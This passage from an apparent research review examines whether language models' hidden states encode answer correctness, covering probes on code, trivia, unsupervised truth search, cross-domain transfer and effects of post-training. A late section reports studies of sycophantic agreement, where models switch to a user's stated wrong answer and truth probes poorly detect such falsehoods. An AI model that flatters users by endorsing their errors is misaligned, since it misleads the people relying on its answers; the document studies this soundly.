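In a second experiment, each model wrote ten programs per task and the researchers ranked them, so the programs being compared had the same author. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the top-ranked program passed its tests. The "benchmark" direction comes from the same benchmark's reference solutions and failed attempts. The "synthetic" direction comes from a handful of tasks for which one model, Llama-3.2-11B, wrote both the right and the wrong program.

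| Model | HumanEval, random | HumanEval, benchmark | HumanEval, synthetic | BigCodeBench, random | BigCodeBench, benchmark | BigCodeBench, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 38.0 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen | 64.5 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| CodeLlama | 35.5 | 35.5 | 31.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| OpenCoder | 76.9 | 63.6 | 80.2 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 8.4 |

On BigCodeBench, the benchmark direction did worse than random choice for all four models, as expected if it partly reflected whether an answer was a reference solution. The synthetic direction can't reflect authorship, and it beat random choice in six of the eight comparisons. This is better evidence of a correctness signal than the first experiment, but it isn't strong. Only a few of the differences between ranking methods were statistically significant, and Mistral's 5.7% on BigCodeBench is about 21 of 367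 tasks, compared with about 13 for random choice.

### Forecasts before any code is written

In *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, Di Cicco (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model, attempt 444 programming tasks. A probe used the hidden state at the last token of each prompt to predict whether the program the model was about to write would pass its tests.

Harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions, so a probe could do well just by detecting prompt length. To control for this, Di Cicco removed the part of each hidden-state dimension that could be predicted linearly from prompt length, and also tested a classifier given only the length. The probe's AUROC was 0.931 with the full hidden state and 0.911 with length removed, while the length-only classifier reached 0.754.

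The hidden state predicts success much better than length does, and most of the advantage remains after the correction. But length is only a rough guide to difficulty, and Di Cicco didn't control for difficulty. Suppose the model solves 90% of the easy half of the tasks and 10% of the hard half. A probe that could only tell easy tasks from hard ones would have an AUROC of 0.90, because it would rank a random success above a random failure 81% of the time and tie 18% of the time, and each tie counts as half.

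A probe like this also can't distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one. It uses only the prompt, so it gives the same forecast whichever program the model then writes.

Di Cicco's second experiment covered 236 cases where the model's first program had failed. The model saw that program and its error message, then tried again. Its hidden state changed in a different direction before successful repairs than before failed ones. The difference between the two average changes had a length of 9.76, compared with an average of 3.64 when Di Cicco shuffled the labels. This difference nearly vanished once Di Cicco corrected for three features of the repair prompts that differed between successes and failures. The original difference was larger than expected by chance, but it seems to have come from what the repair prompt contained.

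### Questions the model will get right

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran a similar test on questions and included a direct check on difficulty. They asked six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, questions from the TriviaQA dataset. For each model, they averaged the hidden states at the end of the questions it went on to answer correctly and subtracted the average for the questions it got wrong. The resulting direction should predict whether the model will answer new questions correctly.

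The comparison method was a classifier trained on the text of the same questions, as represented by a separate OpenAI model. It could learn which questions are hard for a given model, but had no access to that model's hidden states. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the six models. Both methods were trained only on trivia.

| Test questions | Direction in hidden states | Question text only |
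|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Olympic medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Simple sums | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

On trivia, the text classifier did better than the direction for five of the six models, so a probe's success on the kind of question it was trained on may not come from anything the model represents about its own ability. On other topics the direction usually did much better, even on simple sums, which have little in common with trivia. The hidden states therefore seem to carry information about what a particular model can answer, beyond how hard the question looks.

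The word problems come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions that take several steps. Directions trained on these problems did reasonably well on new ones, so the failure was in transferring a direction learned from other questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and arithmetic correctness may have separate directions, but the transferred direction worked on the sums, which are also arithmetic. The difference may instead be that a model can often answer "What is 5 plus 2?" at once, whereas at the end of a word problem it has not yet written down any of the steps.

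The direction may measure confidence. Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions even though the prompt asked for a definite answer, and those questions scored lower than the ones the models answered wrongly. In Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring wrong birth years were often off by only a year or a few years, and the highest-scoring correct ones belonged to people as famous as Einstein and Darwin. If the direction tracked correctness itself, the near misses should have scored low.

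The difference between confidence and correctness matters because next-token prediction rewards confidence directly. A model should put most of its probability on one answer for Einstein's birth year, which appears many times in its training text, and spread it over many answers for a wrestler whose birth year never appears. Where the training text is mostly right, concentrated predictions are usually right too, so a confidence signal can predict correctness even in a model that never checks its answers.

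In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to predict whether six models' answers to trivia and exam questions were right, based on either the hidden states at the first token of the answer or logit lens readings from all the layers. The classifiers were right about 75% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome on trivia was right 57% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, so the result is more impressive for some models than for others. The most informative logit lens features were two measures of how certain the model was at its last layer. However, classifiers that used only the earlier layers did better than those that used only the last one, so the final prediction doesn't contain everything the network has computed about the answer.

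They also gave the models passages that supported the right answer, and copies in which another language model had replaced that answer with a wrong one. False passages often misled the models. Llama 3 8B answered 70.8% of the trivia questions correctly without a passage and 35.8% with a false one. To see whether the models' internals distinguished the passages, Liu and colleagues computed

score = similarity to the passage − λ × contribution of stored knowledge

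The similarity is measured between the hidden state of the output and the parts of the passage the model attended to most. The contribution of stored knowledge is how much the MLPs changed the logit lens prediction, and λ puts the two on the same scale. Across four models, the correct passage scored higher than the false one for 79% of questions on average. When the researchers instead asked the models for their confidence, the models reported higher confidence with the correct passage only about 20% of the time, with ties counted as failures.

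So models can follow a false passage while their internals still tend to distinguish it from a true one, as the weak version of the claim predicts. But the score measures how much a model relies on a passage compared with its memory, and a model may rely more easily on a passage that agrees with its memory. If so, the score would detect agreement with stored knowledge, like the signal in Ravfogel and colleagues' networks, and would distinguish true passages from false ones only where that knowledge is right.

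### Looking like an answer and being the right one

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding a correctness direction from 50 multiple-choice questions. Both start with the hidden state for the question with the right answer. One subtracts the hidden state for the question with no answer, and the other subtracts the average hidden state for the question with a wrong answer. The first direction should partly reflect the presence of any answer, which the paper calls "answer-ness". The second should cancel that out, because wrong options are answers too.

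They then used each direction to choose answers to new science questions from the ARC-Challenge exam set, most of which have four options. The table shows the percentage of questions each method got right.

| Model | Most probable option | Right answer minus no answer | Right answer minus wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0 | 26.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 35.1 | 61.1 |
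| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4 | 27.6 | 66.5 |

The answer-ness direction was the more consistent of the two from question to question, but it was nearly useless for choosing answers in two of the three models. A direction can therefore be very clear in the hidden states without being the one the researcher wants. The exception was layer 12 of the Llama model, where the two directions almost coincided and subtracting the "no answer" state gave 58.0%, better than either method at the layer in the table.

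The direction based on wrong answers also beat the model's own probabilities in two larger models, by 13 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 32 points in Qwen-2.5-7B. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models have more information about correctness than they use when they answer. That would fit the weak version, but a direction found by a probe doesn't necessarily affect the model's output. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) prove for a simpler class of networks that one layer can separate two kinds of input and a later layer can merge them.

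The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions. Directions trained on 50 of its questions were 72% to 81% accurate, compared with 29% to 40% for the models' probabilities. These gains are poor evidence that hidden states record correctness. TurnTrout's decision tree did about as well using only the answers, so the answers' style could explain most of the gains.

Choosing among several answers is also easier than judging one alone. When Armstrong and colleagues scored single answers to the science questions using Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answer's probability. The direction's scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped a great deal.

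### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on labels can learn any feature that happens to match them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

For each yes/no question, the method gives the model the question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A probe turns the two hidden states into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to reduce

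loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe trained on that term alone could output 0.5 for everything, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero. The loss is 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1. Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "yes" state from each "yes" state and the average "no" state from each "no" state, so that the probe doesn't just detect which word came last.

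Averaged over ten datasets and five models, contrast-consistent search was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after a correction for any bias towards one answer, and probes trained with labels were 83.7% accurate. Both methods had a larger lead over the model's own answers in GPT-J, a base model. Its own answers were 56.0% accurate, compared with 61.7% for contrast-consistent search and 78.1% for labelled probes. The datasets included sentiment and topic classification, so these figures only partly measure accuracy on factual questions.

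Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. In UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, this lowered its accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The override account predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from one model, since the misleading prefix had little effect on most of the others.

The method may not isolate truth, because many other properties also have opposite values for a statement and its negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes/no property of the questions gives a probe with zero loss. For example, let h be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise. If the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0 because one of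 the two probabilities is always 0. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also notes that more than one direction can satisfy the loss.

The proof shows that such probes can exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. To test what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them detected the added word perfectly. Two simpler methods that use no labels and pick out the most prominent difference between hidden states also detected the word.

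In a more realistic test, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a plot of the hidden states, the groups for Alice's opinion still contained smaller groups for positive and negative reviews. The hidden states still recorded sentiment, but it was no longer the most prominent difference between them.

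The same weakness explains how Levinstein and Herrmann's probes could have detected negation. Neither the success nor the failure of contrast-consistent search therefore provides much evidence about whether models represent truth. Labels at least specify which answers the probe should group together, so a labelled probe can track Alice's opinion instead of truth only if her opinion matches the labels.

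### How far the signal transfers

A direction that represented correctness in general should work on new kinds of questions. Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that truth probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills but fail on others. Armstrong and colleagues and a later medical study report the same pattern.

Armstrong and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in which models represent different kinds of correctness separately. They compared the directions for science questions, biology questions from the MMLU exam set, and TruthfulQA, using the cosine of the angle between each pair, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Most of the cosines were below 0.17, and none was above 0.31.

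Their transfer results don't fit this explanation well. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science and biology directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.16. Yet using the science direction to select answers to the biology questions was 20 points more accurate than using the model's probabilities. Estimates from 50 examples are noisy, and noise pushes the cosine between two directions towards zero even if they share a component.

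Transfer failed in other cases. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the natural ending of a passage, the science direction scored 11 to 27 points lower than the models' probabilities. This counts against the idea that the direction only detects text that reads naturally, because such a direction should do well on HellaSwag. The direction also failed on free-form trivia answers. When used to choose among five answers the model had written, it picked a correct one 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five.

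Changing the dataset usually changes several things at once, such as topic, style and the way the wrong answers were made. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) varies these separately. Claude rewrote 500 questions from a US medical exam, each with a right and a wrong answer, in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and an internet post. In four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, probes trained on the textbook versions had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in that style.

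| Change | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Different medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Different writing styles | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Questions from an Indian medical entrance exam | 0.21 |

The probes still worked fairly well when the style changed, even though the notes and internet posts were far less predictable than the original questions. A probe that measured only how familiar the wording was would probably have done worse. The two larger models' probes also kept AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.70 on 84 questions that real patients had posted online, while the smaller models' probes dropped to 0.61 and 0.54.

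On the Indian exam, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of its questions in the format of the US exam without changing the answers, but this made no difference. Specialty and style together were too weak to explain the drop, so the researchers suspect the way the wrong answers were written. Their probes' most confident mistakes also included accepting wrong answers that sounded plausible. If the low AUROC and these mistakes have the same cause, the probes rely partly on plausibility and do badly where the wrong options are as plausible as the right ones.

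### Separating correctness from plausibility

Some of these probes read the hidden state when the model is about to give a verdict, so they may be detecting that verdict. Mishra and colleagues' prompts ended by asking whether the answer was medically correct, yes or no, and the hidden state at that point has to contain the coming "yes" or "no". In the two larger models, the probability of "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the probe did. Ribeiro and colleagues' test prompts raise the same problem because they asked about the amount of correctness in a program.

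When a prompt asks a model to judge an answer, the correct verdict is also the continuation that fits the context. The results show that a model can, to some extent, distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the next token depends on the difference. This contradicts the strong version of the claim, unless a correct verdict counts as merely what fits after a request to judge.

Armstrong and colleagues' results on science questions avoid this problem because their prompts contained only a question and an answer, and did not ask the model whether the answer was correct. In all five models, the hidden states after right and wrong answers still differed consistently, and the difference identified the right option more often than the model's probabilities did. Of the results on harder questions, this is the best evidence for a signal of correctness distinct from likelihood.

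This evidence doesn't fully separate correctness from plausibility. A model can give a right answer a low probability because it contains rare words. A direction that measures how well an answer's meaning suits the question, whatever its wording, would then do better than the probabilities. Exam writers try to make wrong options suit the question too, which limits how accurate such a direction could be, but the poor transfer to the Indian medical exam suggests that it might still identify some right answers.

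The separation is clearer for simpler questions. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe still ranked true answers above false ones when the prompt had made the false ones more likely. The closest equivalent for code is ranking programs that each model wrote itself, because the correct program is not necessarily the likely one and authorship doesn't indicate which program is correct. In that test, the direction did slightly better than random choice for most models, but it had no advantage in two of the eight comparisons.

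## How far the pretraining objective is the cause

The claim about next-token prediction is causal, but many of the models researchers have probed had also gone through post-training. If such a model represents correctness, or lets a misleading context override it, either kind of training could be the cause.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows what post-training changed, and saved checkpoints from pretraining show when a signal first appears. To isolate the effect of the loss, researchers would have to train matching networks on the same text with different losses.

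### The same model before and after post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for truth directions in the base model Llama-3.1-8B and two models built from it. One was given only supervised fine-tuning, which is further next-token prediction on example instructions and good responses. The other was Meta's finished instruct model. Each prompt showed four statements labeled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a new one to judge. The truth direction was the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones.

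A probe trained on the base model worked about as well on the instruct model's hidden states as the instruct model's own probe, with accuracy between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher across six datasets. Steering with the base model's direction also flipped the instruct model's verdicts about as well as steering with the instruct model's own direction. The results for Mistral-7B were similar.

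The same method did find a change in the direction for refusing harmful requests. Adding its own refusal direction made the instruct model refuse every request in a harmless set, but adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8% of them. The similarity of the truth directions is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

So next-token pretraining was enough to produce this truth direction. Post-training may have strengthened it, since the base model's probe averaged 89.5% accuracy on the base model's hidden states and 93.2% on the instruct model's. Most of that gain came from statements about cities. But the prompts included examples and asked the model to judge the statement, so even in the base model the direction may partly reflect whether the model is about to output "TRUE" or "FALSE".

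### Becoming certain and becoming right

Post-training made a larger difference in a study of step-by-step reasoning. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) sampled answers at several points along a model's reasoning to estimate how uncertain the model was about its final answer and how much probability it gave to the right one. They computed a correlation that is positive if the right answer tends to become more probable as the model becomes more certain.

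| Model | School maths, base | School maths, instruct | Science, base | Science, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.361 | 0.576 | −0.366 | 0.545 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.315 | 0.755 | −0.028 | 0.712 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.530 | 0.522 | −0.208 | 0.578 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.297 | 0.641 | −0.097 | 0.793 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.682 | 0.744 | 0.344 | 0.666 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.783 | 0.867 | 0.698 | 0.849 |

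On school mathematics, the Llama and Gemma base models tended to assign less probability to the right answer as they became more certain. This is some of the best support for the idea that pretraining teaches models to settle on a likely answer whether or not it is correct.

But the Qwen base models already had strong positive correlations, and they also learned by next-token prediction, so the loss can't explain why they differ from the other models. The difference might come from their training text, for example if it contained more worked solutions.

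Evidence from supervised fine-tuning supports the same conclusion, because fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss and changes the text. In a controlled experiment, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that this kind of fine-tuning was enough to link certainty with correctness. They conclude that the link depends on whether the training text connects reasoning to right answers, and doesn't come from next-token prediction itself.

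The pattern was less regular on other problems. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.795 on school mathematics but −0.775 on harder algebra. The researchers attribute low values on hard problems to the models' limited abilities, which seems odd for a model that specialises in reasoning. They also measured only output probabilities, so a base model with a negative correlation could still have information about the right answer in its hidden states.

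### Rewards for checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the objective. The model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that pass. Correctness directly affects the training signal, so if pretraining had left the model with a poor representation of correctness, one might expect this training to improve it.

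Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested this on 13 checkpoints from the reward training of OLMo-2-1B. They took school mathematics problems that the model had solved and put an error into an early step of each solution, for example by adding 3 to a number. They then used a probe to distinguish the altered solutions from the originals, based on the hidden state at a number in a later step that depended on the error.

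The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across the checkpoints, with no clear trend, and the results for two other kinds of error were equally flat. As a control, the researchers trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. These reached 0.93 at the final answer but were close to chance at the reasoning steps. So this training seems to have changed how the model produces its answer more than how it represents errors.

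The result supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. The share of problems solved on the first try rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement that a change in the hidden states could explain. The first checkpoint also came after 200 steps of reward training on a model that had already been through other post-training, so the study can't show that the error signal came from pretraining.

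Bangera and Gupta also argue that the model already had the necessary knowledge, because it solved 121 of 128 problems (94.5%) at least once in 256 tries at the start and 124 (96.9%) at the end. But with that many tries, a model can also get answers right by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes this objection, noting that base models can reach right answers through wrong or incomplete reasoning, and argues that rewarding right answers also reinforces sound reasoning. This is plausible if, say, sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30%, because the reward then favours sound reasoning on average. A model could therefore learn to reason better while its score over 256 tries hardly changed.

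In another model that score fell. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that reward training improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model's results on competition problems with 16 tries, but made them worse with 256. They also measured how many directions the model's final hidden states effectively use:

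effective dimensions = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i. Variation spread evenly over ten directions gives a value of 10, while two directions with shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. This value rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and fell during reward training.

A fall in the number of dimensions doesn't mean that the model lost information about correctness, because the count can't show whether any of the dimensions represent truth. When the researchers kept only the ten directions with the most variation in Pythia-1B, its accuracy on science questions fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, but removing the top directions had little effect. Much of what the model needs to answer correctly therefore lies in directions that contribute little to the total variation.

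### When the signals appear during pretraining

Checkpoints from pretraining have not been post-trained, so post-training cannot affect results measured on them. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained truth probes on checkpoints of OLMo 3, using a million labels for each probe. The table shows the probes' error.

| Checkpoint | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
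| After 10,000 or 15,000 steps | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of first stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of second stage | 0.105 | – |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

In the smaller model, the error fell by more than half before any post-training. Post-training then lowered it further in both models. The developers changed the mix of text after the first stage, so the later part of the fall may be due to better text rather than more training.

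The steady improvement contrasts with the swings that Wen and colleagues saw in OLMo 3 between answers that are true and answers that sound true. The two results are compatible because labels helped the probes find the information, while the model had to work out from a few examples which property mattered. The model could steadily gain information about truth even if its use of that information fluctuates.

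The signal appears early in Pythia-6.9B's training, but it is hard to say exactly when. Ravfogel and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.383 before training began. An untrained network has learned no facts, so a deviation of that size from 0.5 must be noise or a quirk of the test. The AUROC of 0.587 after 3,000 steps is even closer to 0.5, so it isn't convincing, but the 0.648 after 5,000 steps probably is. By then the model was about 3.5% of the way through training and could complete 43.5% of the facts.

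Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe a related order of learning in Pythia models of several sizes. After a short warm-up, the effective dimensionality of the hidden states rose and later fell. While it rose, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. Most of the improvement on trivia questions came while it fell, after that match had stopped improving. This suggests that the models learned what fits the nearby words before they learned many facts, as one would expect if short patterns lower the loss soonest. The evidence is correlational, though, and recalling a fact is different from representing a statement as true.

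Training a small model from scratch gives researchers more control over what it sees. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter transformer to predict written searches for solutions to a number puzzle. The player combines six numbers to reach a target, and the text records every step, including returns to an earlier position. Early in a search, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be right, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end.

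A signal of task correctness can therefore arise from predicting text alone, at least in a narrow task. By the end of a search, however, the probe may be detecting visible signs of success or failure in the steps already written. The researchers also steered the model along directions found by three methods, one of which they had optimised to make right answers more likely. None of the directions consistently improved the model's reasoning, so the signal meets Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition but not their condition that the model uses the signal.

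### Models trained to restore masked text

Diffusion language models are a test of whether these signals depend on next-token prediction. They learn to restore masked tokens from the text on both sides. To write an answer, such a model starts with only masked tokens and fills them in over many steps.

In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) gave two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, 257 programming tasks and trained probes to predict whether the finished programs would pass their tests. Before either model had filled in any tokens, the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76. A probe on the prompt activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, a next-token model, predicted the diffusion models' success equally well, but was worse at predicting whether Qwen's own programs would work, with an AUROC of 0.69. The early signal therefore seems to reflect mainly how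 hard the task is, a possibility that Di Cicco's forecasts for Qwen3-4B also left open.

As the models generated the programs, the AUROC rose to 0.84 for LLaDA and 0.87 for Dream. Matching the programs for length made no difference, and a classifier that used only length and formatting reached about 0.68 for both models. So the hidden states contain information about the program that length and formatting don't capture. But the Qwen probe read only the prompt, so the study doesn't show whether a next-token model such as Qwen would have an equally strong signal after writing a program.

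The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the loss because both diffusion models had been instruction-tuned, and neither had a matched next-token model trained on the same text. Dream's developers built it from Qwen-2.5, a next-token model, so Dream may have inherited its signal from that model's pretraining. LLaDA is better evidence because its developers trained it from scratch.

If a matched comparison found the same signal under next-token prediction and masked-text prediction, the signal would not depend on predicting text in order. But this would do little to refute the argument from the training objective, because the masked-text loss also depends only on which words appear in which contexts, and it also rewards a common mistake where the text usually contains one. The argument would then apply to learning from text in general. An objective that checks answers against an outside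 standard would be a sharper contrast, but developers usually apply one only after pretraining.

### Text, size and agreement with the user

The content of the training text is the best-supported alternative cause. Krestnikov trained networks from scratch with the same loss and changed only the kind of error in the text. Whether the networks favoured right answers depended on the kind of error. The differences between the Qwen, Llama and Gemma base models are consistent with that result. The claim that next-token prediction teaches fit rather than correctness is therefore misleading without a description of the training text.

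Model size also matters, though studies often change something else along with it. At the end of OLMo 3's first stage, the truth probe's error was about a third lower in the larger model. Bao and colleagues found the most consistent truth directions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was their largest model but also an instruct model. Llama-3.1-8B did much better than Llama-2-7B, but Meta trained it on far more text, which is a likelier explanation than its extra billion parameters.

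The reversals are stronger in the larger versions of Gemma 3, which suggests that larger models also respond more to context. Reaching the lowest possible loss requires both knowing facts and adjusting to the context. A larger network can get closer to that loss, so it makes sense that both abilities grow together.

Post-training can also reward agreement with the user, which would make a model follow a false statement for reasons unrelated to predicting text. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly until the prompt stated a wrong answer. As Ye and colleagues did with off-by-one sums, they replaced attention head outputs with those from a prompt without the false statement. They measured how far each replacement restored the right answer, on a scale where 0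 means no effect and 1 means full recovery.

Some attention heads in earlier layers carry the stated answer, and others in later layers retrieve the answer the model gives. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the base and instruct models. The instruct model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116 in that model, but these ten heads averaged only 0.051 in the base model. For the late heads, the averages were almost identical, at 0.118 and 0.117. Pretraining had therefore already produced a way for a false statement to change the answer, and post-training more than doubled its strength. This fits Schouten and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to treat assertions as true.

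This comparison covers one model and only questions on which both versions followed the false statement, so it doesn't show how often each version does so. It does suggest that experiments on instruct models overstate how much pretraining alone makes a model follow a user's mistake.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found a related change in truth probes. It tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could distinguish cases where a model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its own. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Post-training may therefore partly explain why probes fail to detect falsehoods told to please the user, although 0.74 is also a weak result.

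### Mathematical proofs by post-trained models

AI systems proved major mathematical results in 2026, so post-trained models can be right about very hard problems. These results don't show what models learn to represent from pretraining alone, because developers had also trained them on worked solutions and rewarded them for answers that passed a check. Either step could have created or strengthened the representations the models used to produce the proofs.

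A system that checks its own attempts also only needs to be right occasionally. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. A proof checker can then pick out the valid proof, even if nothing in the model's hidden states distinguishes it from the failures.

To find out what pretraining contributed, researchers would need to test the base model from which such a system was built, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They could give it valid and invalid proofs of the same theorems, matched for style and length, and check whether a probe of its activations can distinguish the valid proofs from the invalid ones.
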